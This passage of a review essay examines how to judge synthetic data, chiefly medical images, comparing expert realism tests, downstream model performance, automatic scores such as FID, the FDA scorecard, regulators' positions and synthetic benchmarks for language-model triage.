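- Test on real cases. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, built a classifier to fail by training it on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. It was wrong on 0.5% of synthetic test images and 99.25% of real ones. Ordinary training would almost never produce such a model, and across 90 ordinary network designs the two error rates rose and fell together. A synthetic test is therefore a rough guide, but it guarantees nothing.
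- Keep test patients out of the generator's training set. The split in the first step of Hyland and colleagues' procedure does this, provided that all of a patient's records go to the same side.
- Give both models the same number of training steps. A model that makes as many passes through twice as much data gets twice as many updates. In *Synscapes*, the FRRN network trained for 100,000 steps on synthetic streets and another 100,000 on real ones, and reached 74.5, compared with 68.3 for real streets alone. Longer training may explain part of that gain.
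- Include ordinary augmentation as a rival. Developers can flip, rotate, stretch or brighten real images at almost no cost, and synthetic images should do better than that. The network trained on real scans in the SynthSeg comparison had the same kinds of random distortion as SynthSeg itself.
- Repeat the training with several random seeds. A seed fixes chance elements such as the network's starting values and the order of its training data. In one of Odunlami and colleagues' simple simulations, where the synthetic data missed part of the real data, some runs did as well as possible and others no better than guessing.
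- Choose the mixing ratio, meaning the proportion of synthetic to real data, on validation data. These are real cases that belong to neither the training set nor the test set.

Choosing the ratio on the test set can produce a false gain. Suppose the synthetic images have no effect, and test accuracy varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The developers train one baseline and one model for each ratio, then report the ratio with the highest test accuracy.

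| Ratios tried | Average false gain (percentage points) | Chance that the best ratio beats the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 8 | 1.4 | 89% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 95% |

Even when synthetic data makes no difference, a developer who tries eight ratios of synthetic to real data will usually find one that seems to help. To avoid being misled, they can choose a ratio on the validation data, retrain both that model and the baseline with new seeds, and only then evaluate them on the test set. The measured gain will then average zero.

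*The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) reports that the best mix was 60 to 80 real images per 100 synthetic ones. That mix was chosen by test accuracy, so some of the peak may be luck. Ravuri and Vinyals added synthetic images to ImageNet in several amounts and at several quality settings. At best, this raised top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the classifier's five best guesses, by about 0.2 percentage points. Two ways of training the same classifier agreed only to within 0.4 points, so that gain could easily be noise.

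Hyland and colleagues were more careful in choosing among the synthetic datasets that their generator produced at different stages of training. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for checking, and based the choice on only three of the seven tasks. The other four are therefore a fairer test of how the dataset would perform on a task its developers had not considered.

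Even a well-controlled gain is specific to the test set and the amount of real data used. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Potential of Synthetic Data to Replace Real Data*, trained networks to find people in drone images, using synthetic images and between 20 and 200 real ones from a single dataset. They tested the networks on four other datasets and averaged three runs. The synthetic images helped on all four, but how much depended on the dataset and the number of real images. Hospitals therefore have reason to insist on external validation.

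### Real images from the generator's own training set

A synthetic dataset can pass all these controls and still be a poor choice if better real images are available. An image generator learns from a large collection of real images, and developers could search that collection for useful examples instead of generating new ones. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compares images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with real images retrieved from LAION-2B, the collection of two billion captioned images used to train it.

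For each of five recognition tasks, they built one training set by prompting the generator and another by searching LAION-2B for images that matched the class names. They removed retrieved images that also appeared in the test sets. Then they used each set to continue training CLIP, a network already trained on LAION-2B. They ran at least three seeds and made their choices on validation data.

The largest gain from synthetic images was in telling aircraft models apart. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 synthetic images, but to 82.7% with the same number of retrieved images. It took 500,000 synthetic images to match 15,000 retrieved ones, and adding synthetic images to the full retrieved set made the results worse. Retrieved images did at least as well as synthetic ones on the other four tasks.

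Geng and colleagues found two causes. Many synthetic aircraft had incorrect details, such as an Airbus A320 with the wrong number of engines or wheels, which an aircraft expert could have spotted before any model was trained. The generator also left blurs and other small flaws. To separate the two effects, they added noise to retrieved photographs and used Stable Diffusion to remove it. This introduced the small flaws but, at moderate noise levels, kept the engines and wheels correct. Models trained on these altered photographs were less accurate on aircraft than models trained on the originals, but more accurate than models trained on fully synthetic images.

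Developers cannot use this control when the generator's training data is secret or consists of patient records that a hospital cannot share. In those cases, synthetic data may be the only way to benefit from the original data. Geng and colleagues could test only versions of Stable Diffusion, because no other modern text-to-image model had public training data at the time.

*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) describes a method that focuses on generating images that are difficult for the classifier. Models trained on these images did better on ImageNet than models trained on earlier synthetic datasets, despite using 56 million fewer images. They also outperformed models trained on real images when tested on sketches or artistic versions of ImageNet's objects. Training on real sketches retrieved from the generator's training set might have worked as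 well or better.

*SynGallery* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for synthetic images over the real images they were made from. Its synthetic images place paintings from real catalogue photographs in a virtual gallery and show them from several viewpoints. A model trained on 12,403 of these images scored 73.5 out of 100 at recognising individual artworks, while one trained on the same number of catalogue photographs scored 67.2. The rendering program probably helped by adding information the photographs lack about how a flat picture looks from the side. Stable Diffusion could not add comparable information about aircraft, because it was trained on the same collection that Geng and colleagues searched.

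## The case for letting the intended use decide

A third view is that the right test depends on what the synthetic data is used for, so neither expert judgement nor downstream performance suits every case. Synthetic training data provides examples for a model to learn from, and developers can still check the trained model on real cases. Odd-looking data is therefore harmless if the model learns the right thing from it, as happened with SynthSeg's randomly coloured brains. Synthetic data can also replace patients in a clinical trial, or real cases in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases for comparing models. People then draw conclusions from the synthetic data itself, so those conclusions have to match the ones real data would have given.

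The European research project SYNTHIA plans both kinds of use. SYNTHIA's *Lung Cancer* describes plans to test whether synthetic lung nodules improve models, and to generate external control arms, which are groups of artificial patients to compare with real patients on a new treatment. Suppose 60 of 100 patients on a new drug survive for two years, and 60 would have survived without it. If only 50 of 100 synthetic patients in the control arm survive, the useless drug will seem to save ten lives in every hundred. The same error would not harm a model that learns to outline nodules, because that model never uses the survival data.

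AI-generated control arms are also hard to check. Duke-Margolis (2025), a health policy institute, cites Canada's Drug Agency on using them when a placebo group would be unethical. Those trials have no real control group to compare with the generated one.

The risk also depends on how a trial uses the data. The MRCT Center (2026), which studies clinical trials, describes AI-generated digital twins as predictions of how a particular participant would do under alternative scenarios. Some trials keep a real, randomly chosen control group and use the twins only to adjust for differences between patients. Poor predictions mostly make the result of such a trial less precise, but they can make it wrong if the twins replace the control group.

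### Synthetic mammograms in device trials

In November 2026, researchers from Virginia Tech and three other universities published a method in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* for checking whether synthetic images can replace patients' images in trials of medical devices. Yulia Gel, a statistician at Virginia Tech, wants such trials to "reach the same conclusions we would get with real people" (Healthcare in Europe, *Building trust in AI-generated health data*, 2026). Her team tested the method by comparing synthetic mammograms with real patient data across different radiation doses.

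The method combines statistics with computational topology, which describes shapes by features such as separate pieces and holes. The American Statistical Association lists Gel as co-author of an August 2026 talk on comparing sets of biomedical images with a topological technique called persistent homology, so the new method probably uses it too. *From Persistence to Survival* (2026) explains that persistent homology tracks when pieces, loops and voids appear and disappear as the scale changes. For a mammogram, the steps could be:

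1. Keep only the pixels darker than some threshold, and raise the threshold gradually from black to white.
2. Record the brightness b at which each feature appears and the brightness d at which it disappears. A bright fleck of calcium appears as a hole once darker pixels surround it, say at 120, and disappears when the threshold reaches its own brightness, say 200.
3. Calculate each feature's persistence, d − b. The fleck's is 80, while a speck of noise might have a persistence of 3.
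4. Test whether the features of the real and synthetic images differ by more than chance would explain.

This comparison can reveal structural differences that average brightness would hide, but it misses others. A mirror image has exactly the same features as the original, so persistent homology alone would not detect that every heart in a set of chest X-rays was on the wrong side. As with a visual Turing test, finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none.

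The comparison can also be too strict. If synthetic breasts are slightly too dense, a trial of two scanners may still pick the right one, because the error affects both scanners. Gel's goal concerns the trial's conclusion, and image similarity is only indirect evidence about that.

The FDA is exploring synthetic data as a way to cut device trials from years to months. Its devices centre, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health supported the research through a joint programme on digital twins. Gel's team and the FDA are now discussing how to adapt the method to evaluate devices before and after they go on sale.

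Researchers can sometimes check a conclusion directly. William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes synthetic versions of brain scans from people asked to tap their fingers. The synthetic scans showed activity where there should have been none, so a neuroscientist relying on them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which areas control the fingers. The researchers then found a transformation that brought the synthetic scans much closer to the real ones, but they could do this only because they had real scans for comparison.

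### Synthetic test cases for language models

Disasters with many casualties are rare and hard to record, so there are few real cases for testing whether a language model can sort the injured by urgency. In *Syn-STARTS*, Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) had one language model write such cases for testing others. The cases follow START, a standard procedure with four coloured tags: green for patients who can walk, black for those who do not breathe even after a rescuer opens the airway, red for other patients with dangerous problems in breathing, circulation or consciousness, and yellow for the rest. A program checked that each tag followed from the patient's vital signs, that the vital signs were medically possible and that the written description matched them. The final collection had 2,000 cases.

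Hagiwara and colleagues showed three doctors 20 pairs of cases, each with one synthetic case and one written by people, and the doctors could not tell which was synthetic. Those 60 judgements are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell them apart. The team then measured six models' accuracy on 54 expert-written cases and on ten synthetic sets with the same mix of tags.

| Model | Accuracy on expert-written cases | Average accuracy on synthetic cases |
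|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 85% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.92, and Hagiwara and colleagues conclude that the synthetic cases are a trustworthy substitute for expert-written ones. But one of the six models, Mistral 7B, did badly on both sets, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.55.

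Correlation also doesn't measure differences in score level. Claude Opus 4 scored 26 points higher on the synthetic cases than on the expert-written ones, so a hospital that relied on the synthetic cases would think the model far more accurate than its expert-written score suggests. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku tied on the expert-written cases but were 27 points apart on the synthetic ones. The top model also differed between the two sets, although GPT-4's lead over Claude Opus 4 on the expert-written cases is only about three patients and could be chance. The synthetic cases are good enough to show that Mistral 7B is the worst of the six models, but not to choose among the others or to estimate how often a model will be right.

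Writing more synthetic cases would not fix this. Claude Opus 4's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 points across sets of 12 cases. With 200 cases per set, the standard deviation fell to under 2 points, but the average stayed at 92% or 93%.

The synthetic cases may be easier. They contained about 187 different words per set, compared with 310 in the expert-written set, and descriptions that state the vital signs plainly are more likely to pass the automatic checks. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that strict checking limits the variety of the writing. The expert-written cases are also an imperfect standard, because they come from training materials rather than real disasters.

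For some benchmarks, the people who will use the model are the best judges of realism. For *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) worked with social workers in US schools, who describe classroom situations to a chatbot and ask it for questions to discuss with teachers. The researchers generated test prompts in two ways. The baseline gave a language model a short description of the field and three example prompts. The other method added a detailed form, refined with social workers, that described who uses the chatbot, what a good answer involves and what should vary between prompts.

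Six social workers each reviewed five prompts per method. They rated the writing style of the form-based prompts 4.2 out of 5 for realism, compared with 3.0 for the baseline, and five of the six preferred the form-based prompts overall. An automatic measure of style did not detect this difference. It compared the prompts with examples that several social workers had polished together, which may not be how one of them would write to a chatbot. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only six people, three of whom had helped to refine the form.

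For this benchmark, a realistic prompt is one that a social worker would actually send. The social workers had seen nearly all the situations in real classrooms, but they would not take some of them to a chatbot, which a general test of realism would miss. A teacher not helping a child open a snack bag is too small an incident, and an emergency needs action straight away.

Five prompts were too few for the social workers to judge variety, so Truong and colleagues measured coverage automatically. The form-based prompts covered 23% of the possible combinations of people, observations and interpretations, compared with 16% for the baseline. They do not recommend maximising every score, because the best balance depends on the intended use. Truong and colleagues did not test whether models rank the same way on these prompts as on real ones, a comparison that Hagiwara and colleagues made for triage.

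### A scorecard and a clinical protocol

Zamzmi and colleagues at the FDA propose a scorecard to accompany each synthetic medical dataset and state its intended use. It has seven criteria for the data itself, followed by separate sections for task performance and expert readers' judgements.

| Part of the scorecard | What evaluators check | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | How closely the data matches real data overall | Calculation |
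| Coverage | How much of the real variety it contains | Calculation |
| Constraint | Whether examples obey known limits, such as those of anatomy | Calculation, using limits from experts or real data |
| Completeness | Whether it includes the information the task needs | Calculation |
| Consistency | Whether quality is even across patient groups and over time | Calculation |
| Compliance | Whether it meets privacy, format and legal requirements | Calculation and the provider's own checks |
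| Comprehension | Whether users can understand how it was made | People's judgement of the documentation |
| Task performance | How well it works for a specific task | Performance |
| Reader study | Whether it is realistic and clinically relevant | Expert judgement |

Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, turned six of the seven criteria into free software, leaving compliance to the dataset's provider. To score constraint, for example, the evaluators choose K rules and calculate the share of N synthetic examples that break at least one of them:

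Constraint violation rate = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ I(sᵢ, cₖ)

Here I is 1 if example sᵢ breaks rule cₖ and 0 otherwise, so an image that breaks three rules counts once. The software can take its limits from the range of values in real images. SynthSeg's training images would break such limits by design, so a high violation rate is not always a reason to reject training data.

Kahaki and colleagues tried the software on synthetic tissue slides, mammograms and head CT scans. The tissue slides generally matched real ones well, but about 44% of their accompanying information was missing, compared with 12% for the real slides. The missing information would matter in a study comparing age groups, but hardly at all for a model that learns to outline cell nuclei. The head scans, which came from a physics simulator, varied much less in brightness than real scans. This is a bigger problem for a developer who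 wants to know how a model copes with different hospitals' scanners than for one who plans to randomise the brightness before training.

The Clinical Evaluation of Medical Image Synthesis protocol, by Gatoula and colleagues, relies entirely on people. In its five procedures, specialists view a mixture of real and synthetic images, synthetic images alone, real images alone, pairs, and groups. For single images, they say whether each is real, how hard that was to decide, and why they decided that way. They also diagnose each image and rate its quality. Colour and texture influenced most decisions in the mixed set. In the all-synthetic set, the specialists called the anatomy unrealistic in 38% of the cases where they correctly identified an image as synthetic, and in none of the cases where they mistook it for real.

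The protocol does not include training a model. Gatoula and colleagues argue that most earlier studies measured the effect on a model's performance without checking whether the images were clinically plausible. They also hope that doctors will learn from synthetic images. For that use, the diagnosis task is close to a performance test, since an image that specialists cannot diagnose correctly would be a poor teaching example.

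### Regulators' positions

US, UK and EU authorities have shown interest in synthetic data, but the documents described here set no general pass mark. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes T-SYNTH, a set of simulated three-dimensional breast images. Its stated purpose is to train AI systems or to test them comparatively. A comparative test can show which of two systems is better without showing how accurate either will be on patients. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024) likewise recommends synthetic examples for quick tests of comparative trends. FDA researchers developed the scorecard and its software, but Kahaki and colleagues state that their findings do not necessarily represent the agency's official position.

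The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, worked with the PHG Foundation, a health policy group, on Reich, Mitchell and colleagues' *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*. The paper emphasises fidelity, representativeness and transparency, and says that synthetic data needs particular consideration when it makes up a substantial part of the evidence for a device. It offers manufacturers questions to consider and is not official guidance.

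An industry opinion piece in MedCity News (2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency has accepted a digital twin method for the primary analysis of certain mid- and late-stage drug trials. It also says that an EU proposal of December 2025 to simplify medical device rules acknowledged that computer simulations can help show safety and performance. The proposal covers simulation in general rather than synthetic training data. Yalic and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a 2025 white paper from a European data industry and research association, still found uncertainty about the law and benchmarking standards. They call for shared benchmarks and for sandboxes, which let developers try new methods under supervision.

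### When two tests conflict

The main objection to this view is that developers can't tell from a long checklist which test to follow when two disagree. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) describes two sets of synthetic mammograms with FID scores in the usual range for such images, but neither set had the same distribution of breast sizes as the real mammograms. A developer with both results still has to decide whether to use the images.

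Zamzmi and colleagues reply that users can give more weight to the measures critical for their application and set thresholds to suit it. They recommend publishing the individual scores alongside any combined score, so that a good average cannot hide a serious fault. Kahaki and colleagues go further: they set no fixed pass marks and leave users to interpret the scores together with expert judgement.

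On this view, users should name the decision that the data will inform, then ask which faults could change it. If the mammograms are for training a model, its performance on real patients determines whether they are good enough, and the wrong breast sizes are a clue to where it may fail. If they are for a trial of a scanner that works less well on large breasts, the wrong sizes could change the result even if the FID score is good.

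The scorecard follows this logic only partly. Zamzmi and colleagues call a match with patient data a necessary first step, but SynthSeg's success contradicts this for training data. Little evidence supports the weights so far, because Kahaki and colleagues are still studying how the scores relate to performance on real tasks.

The hardest cases are those where nobody can obtain the real result, such as a trial in which a placebo would be unethical. Researchers can still test the generator on a past trial that had a real control group, to see whether the synthetic patients would have led to the same conclusion about the drug. A generator that fails should not replace a control group in a new trial. Even a generator that passes might fail on a new drug or a different kind of patient, so the past trial should be as similar to the new one as possible.

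## Whether realistic medical images train better models

If realism predicts usefulness, developers can ask experts to choose between generators instead of training a model on each one's images. To test this, researchers would need several generators trained on the same real images. Experts would score each generator's images for realism. The researchers would then train the same model with each set of images, measure the gain in performance on the same real patients, and check whether generators with higher realism scores also gave larger gains.

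Most medical studies test only one generator, report that experts struggled to recognise its images as synthetic and that a model improved, and leave readers to infer a connection. But one generator passing both tests is not evidence of a connection. Suppose that 80% of generators can fool experts, 80% can improve a model, and the two are independent. Then 64% of one-generator studies would still report both successes.

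A study that compares few generators can detect only a strong correlation between realism and gain. To pass the usual significance test, the correlation has to reach 0.88 with five generators, 0.63 with ten and 0.50 with sixteen. The generators should also differ in little besides realism, since a generator that makes more realistic images may also make more varied ones. Some SynthSeg experiments are unusual because they changed only the realism of the training images.

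### What 160 studies report

The review by Folguera-Profitós and colleagues, published in *JMIR AI* in October 2026, included only studies that measured downstream performance. Of its 160 studies, 50 also used human readers, 101 used automatic measures of image quality, and 47 did not assess the images. The review summarises image quality and downstream performance separately, so it does not estimate how closely they are related.

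Adding synthetic images to real ones raised AUC by a median of 4.0%, sensitivity by 5.3% and specificity by 1.5%. For models that outline organs or tumours, the Dice score rose by only 1.2%, and it fell by 10.2% when synthetic images replaced the real ones. These are relative changes, so a 4.0% gain raises an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.83. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues suggest that outlining may benefit less because each label has to match its image along the whole border of a lesion, but they have not tested this.

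The medians are not estimates of the average effect. To calculate one, reviewers normally give each study's result xᵢ a weight based on its standard error SEᵢ, which measures how far the result could be off by chance:

Pooled estimate = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

Pooling gives more weight to more precise results. If a small study finds a gain of 8% with a standard error of 4, and a large one finds 1% with a standard error of 1, the pooled estimate is 1.4%, compared with a midpoint of 4.5%. More than 80% of the studies in the review did not fully report the sample size and variance needed for this calculation, and the studies differed so much in their diseases, scanners, generators and measures that a single average would have meant little. In the published medians, therefore, a result from a few dozen patients counts as much as one from thousands, and a study that reported several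 results could count several times.

Selective reporting could also inflate the medians. Suppose synthetic images have no effect, and chance alone makes the measured changes vary with a standard deviation of 3%. If only the studies that find a gain are published, the median published gain will be 2%. Researchers can inflate the figure further by trying several mixing ratios, networks and measures and reporting the best result. The review doesn't estimate how much selective reporting occurred. It excluded preprints and conference papers, which may contain some of the disappointing results.

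The reviewers judged 60 studies (38%) to have a low risk of bias, 67 to raise some concerns and 33 to raise serious ones. Statistical reporting was the weakest area, with only 16% of studies rated as low concern. These ratings are rough, because no validated checklist exists for such studies and the two reviewers agreed only 55% of the time before discussing their differences.

### Studies that ran both tests

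Studies that used both human readers and a trained model show that some of the gains are fragile. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* (2022), Prezja, Paloneva and colleagues showed 30 real and 30 synthetic knee X-rays to ten radiologists and five orthopaedic surgeons, who told real from synthetic correctly 61% of the time on average. The team then trained a network to separate knees with little or no osteoarthritis from knees with mild to severe disease. The network classified 71.2% of the test images correctly when trained on 200 real images, 75.8% when 400 synthetic images were added, and 67.4% when trained on 200 synthetic images instead of the real ones.

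The test set had only 132 images, so the gain amounts to six more correct answers and the drop to five fewer. On a separate validation set of the same size, the network with 400 added images got two fewer right than the one trained on real images alone. Its loss, which also reflects how confident the network was in each answer, improved on both sets. The synthetic images may well have helped, but the experiment is too small to show by how much.

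A brain tumour study has a different problem, because it used realism to decide when to stop training and so has no set of less realistic images for comparison. In *Generative adversarial network for glioblastoma ensures morphologic variations*, Park, Eun and colleagues (2021) trained a GAN to produce MRI scans of glioblastomas, an aggressive type of tumour, with a mutation in a gene called IDH. About 8% of glioblastomas carry this mutation, which affects the patient's outlook and possible treatment. The researchers kept training the GAN until two neuroradiologists found its images hard to distinguish from real ones. At that point, one neuroradiologist was right 55% of the time and the other 62%.

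The diagnostic model in this study was a formula that combined features neuroradiologists had noted down, such as where the tumour was and how sharp its edge looked, and it did not use the images themselves. When Park and colleagues added 38 synthetic tumours to the 118 real ones, the number of correct diagnoses among 44 new patients rose from 37 to 40 with one reader's notes and from 38 to 41 with the other's. The second reader's figures are doubtful, because the sensitivity and specificity in the same paper imply 28 and 38 correct diagnoses rather than 38 and 41. The benefit also depended on leaving out the patient's age, which any hospital would have on record. With age included, adding the synthetic tumours lowered the first reader's AUC from 0.87 to 0.83 and barely changed the second reader's.

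The synthetic tumours were also unrepresentative as a set. A patchy pattern of contrast appeared in 24 of the 38 synthetic tumours but in only 11 of the 38 real ones with the mutation, probably because the generator had also learned from lower-grade tumours, in which the pattern is more common. Two readers looking for fakes had no reason to notice this, because each patchy tumour could have been real.

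Jang, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs*, trained one generator mainly on abnormal chest X-rays and another on normal ones. Six radiologists told real images from synthetic ones with 67% accuracy in a test of the first generator and 70% in a test of the second. The paper concludes, based mainly on the radiologists' low agreement with one another (kappa was 0.10 and 0.14), that they could not tell the images apart. But two of the six were right about 90% of the time in the first test, while two others were close to chance.

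Adding synthetic X-rays raised a classifier's accuracy from 91.0% to 93.3% and its AUC from 0.96 to 0.98. When Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 training images, the AUC was 0.98 with or without the synthetic ones, even though these were just as realistic as before. A generator's usefulness therefore depends partly on how much real data the developer already has, and experts can't judge that by looking at the images.

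The most convincing synthetic images in this group barely improved the classifier trained with them. In *Histopathological Assessment of Myocardial Ischemia-Reperfusion Injury Using Transformer-Based Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated microscope images of heart muscle injured when its blood supply returns after a blockage. Two pathologists tried to tell 100 real images from 100 synthetic ones and were right 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Adding the synthetic images raised the classifier's AUC from 0.978 to 0.982 on validation data, a difference that was not statistically significant, and from 0.982 to 0.983 on test data.

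The small gain doesn't show that realism is useless, because the classifier had almost no room to improve and synthetic images never made up more than 10% of its training data. It is also unclear which images the pathologists saw, since the paper describes two generators. Still, the pathologists' score alone gave no reason to expect such a small gain.

Researchers can also ask readers for a diagnosis, which is closer to what a model has to learn. In a 2023 study, five radiologists from three university hospitals were right 66% of the time when they sorted chest X-rays into real and synthetic. They then correctly diagnosed 74% of 103 synthetic X-rays and 59% of 103 real ones. The difference came from enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs, and was not significant for small lung masses or normal X-rays. The likely explanation is that the generator exaggerates large, distinctive signs of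 disease, since these make an image pass as an example of its class.

A synthetic X-ray with an exaggerated heart is still correctly labelled, and it may help a model learn the main sign of the disease, but it could also leave the model unprepared for borderline cases. In this study, adding synthetic X-rays raised the best network's accuracy on a separate public collection from 78.7% to 83.9%, so any such harm was smaller than the benefit, at least for the cases in that collection.

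Not every generator exaggerates. In *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance* (2018), an early study that tested both expert judgement and downstream performance, two radiologists sorted real and synthetic liver lesions into three types. One was 78% accurate on both the real and the synthetic lesions, and the other was 69% accurate on both. They could still tell real lesions from synthetic ones with 63% and 59% accuracy.

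The table lists the five studies that give comparable figures, ordered by how hard their images were to recognise as synthetic, with the hardest first.

| Images | Readers' accuracy at telling real from synthetic | Model's accuracy with real data only | Model's accuracy with synthetic data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tissue (Liu, Xu and colleagues) | 47% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Brain tumours (Park and colleagues), first reader's notes | 55% and 62% | 84.1% | 90.9% |
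| Knees (Prezja and colleagues) | 61% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Chest X-rays, three hospitals | 66% | 78.7% | 83.9% |
| Chest X-rays (Jang and colleagues) | 67% and 70% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

The table is not good evidence for or against a correlation between realism and performance gains. The two smallest gains are in the studies whose models were already right more than 90% of the time, which probably explains the differences better than realism does. The readers' scores are also close together, and every study reports a gain, so the table includes no cases where the images were obviously fake or where adding them made a model worse.

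### Automatic scores in place of experts

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers usually compare generators with automatic scores. The most common is FID, which summarises a neural network's output for each set of images by an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and calculates the distance between the two summaries:

FD² = |μ_real − μ_syn|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_syn − 2(Σ_real Σ_syn)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the two averages are, and the second measures how differently the two sets vary. The result depends heavily on the network used. Many researchers have replaced the usual network, trained on ImageNet, with one trained on medical images, hoping it will detect what a doctor would notice.

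*Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, presented by Woodland, Castelo and colleagues at the MICCAI conference in 2024, tested whether that works. They trained sixteen generators, four each for chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and heart MRI, and scored all of them with seven networks trained on ImageNet and four trained on RadImageNet, a large collection of medical scans. Five specialists with medical degrees then rated the realism of ten real and ten synthetic images for each generator.

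The scores from the ImageNet networks mostly agreed with one another and with the specialists, but the scores from the medical networks did not. For liver CT, the medical networks' scores ranked one generator among the worst of the four, even though the specialists found its images the most realistic and RadImageNet contains about 300,000 CT scans. Woodland and colleagues think that a network trained to find disease may focus on small regions of an image and ignore the rest.

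The paper's evidence that any score tracks expert opinion is weaker than it suggests. It describes the correlation of 0.475 for the best network, SwAV, as significant, but the p-value of 0.064 is above the paper's own threshold of 0.05 for correlations. With sixteen generators, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.79, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

The human judgements were not consistent either. Three radiologists looked through 35 synthetic chest X-rays per generator and ranked the generators in the same order as the ImageNet networks did. But in the specialists' test with ten synthetic images, the generator the radiologists ranked third fooled people as often as the one they ranked first. One radiologist had seen obviously distorted anatomy in several of the third-ranked generator's images, and ten images may have been too few to include many of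 those. If experts' rankings change with the task and the number of images, no automatic score can match all of them.

Other studies report conflicting results about medical networks. *Three-dimensional Bone Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) compared three automatic realism scores with two experts' ratings of 64 synthetic bone scans. The score based on the usual ImageNet network showed no clear relation to the ratings. A score based on a network trained on medical data followed both experts' ratings fairly well, but none of the three scores matched them closely.

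*CheXGenBench* (2025) scored eleven chest X-ray generators with two medical networks, and the results depended heavily on which network was used. The older network gave five of the generators the same distance, 0.001, while RadDino, a newer network designed for X-rays, gave those five distances from 54 to 122. RadDino also ranked another generator ahead of two of the five, although the older network had placed it well behind all of them. The benchmark adopts RadDino because it separates the generators better, but well-separated scores can still be in the wrong order. Checking the order would require experts or a downstream test.

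Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, damaged real brain scans in known ways to find faults that automatic scores miss. Almost none of the scores changed when they blurred the edges of tumours, which a surgeon or radiotherapist needs to see clearly. FID and similar distances improved when they replaced up to 45% of the images with copies from a training set, and also when they removed every scan with the rarest of three artery layouts, a fifth of the scans. A developer who relied on those distances would have preferred a generator that copied patients' scans, or one that left out the rarest layout.

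They also compared the scores with what they call downstream performance, although no model was trained on the images. Instead, they used a program that already knew how to outline blood vessels or tumours:

1. The program outlines the vessels or tumour in a damaged or synthetic scan.
2. Nobody knows the true outline in a synthetic scan, so a second network estimates the Dice score that the program would have earned. It learned to do this from real scans with known outlines, some of them deliberately spoiled.
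3. The average estimate is the score for that set of images.

This score did fall when tumour edges were blurred, from 0.95 to 0.85. It also ranked three generators of blood vessel scans differently from the automatic measures. The GAN beat the variational autoencoder on several distance measures but scored 0.67, while the autoencoder scored 0.86 and a diffusion model 0.91.

These results are good evidence that a low FID can hide damage that matters, but weaker evidence about training. A program trained on real scans will do well on images that resemble them, so its score is closer to a test of realism, with the program in place of the expert. SynthSeg's randomly coloured brains would probably have scored lower, even though they train models very well. The score also barely changed, from 0.907 to 0.904, when Deo and colleagues removed the rarest artery layout. A model trained on such a set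 might do worse on patients with that layout, but an existing program that outlines one scan at a time can't reveal that the layout is missing.

### What radiologists see when they are not looking for fakes

In most reader tests, people know that some images are synthetic and search for flaws. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how radiologists treat synthetic images during ordinary work. For their framework, GazeVal, they used RoentGen to make X-rays from real patients' written reports, and a radiologist removed those with serious faults. Sixteen other radiologists then viewed 30 of the remaining images mixed with 30 real ones while a camera recorded their eye movements 500 times a second.

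In the first session, the radiologists gave diagnoses without knowing that any image was synthetic. Their findings agreed with the original report for 55% of the real X-rays and 59% of the synthetic ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They spent about half a minute on each image, real or synthetic, and looked over about 86% of its area. In the second session, about ten days later, they had to say which images were synthetic. They correctly identified 74% of the synthetic images and 86% of the real ones, taking about eight seconds on each.

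A majority vote of all sixteen radiologists was right for 96.7% of the images. The paper's abstract uses a nearly identical figure to argue that the generator falls short, but individual radiologists missed a quarter of the fakes. The gap between the group and individual results suggests that the radiologists noticed different flaws, so their errors cancelled out in the vote. They objected most to the bones, medical devices, blood vessels and fine lung tissue.

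The eye-tracking data is less informative than the diagnoses. The radiologists' first glances fell in similar places on real and synthetic X-rays (correlation 0.47 in the diagnostic session), but the places where they looked longest matched less well (0.17). Wong and colleagues read this as a sign that synthetic images hold attention differently, but without the same comparison between two sets of real X-rays, it is hard to know whether 0.17 is unusually low. The task had the clearest effect on where radiologists looked. The areas a radiologist examined when making a diagnosis and when spotting fakes overlapped by 73%.

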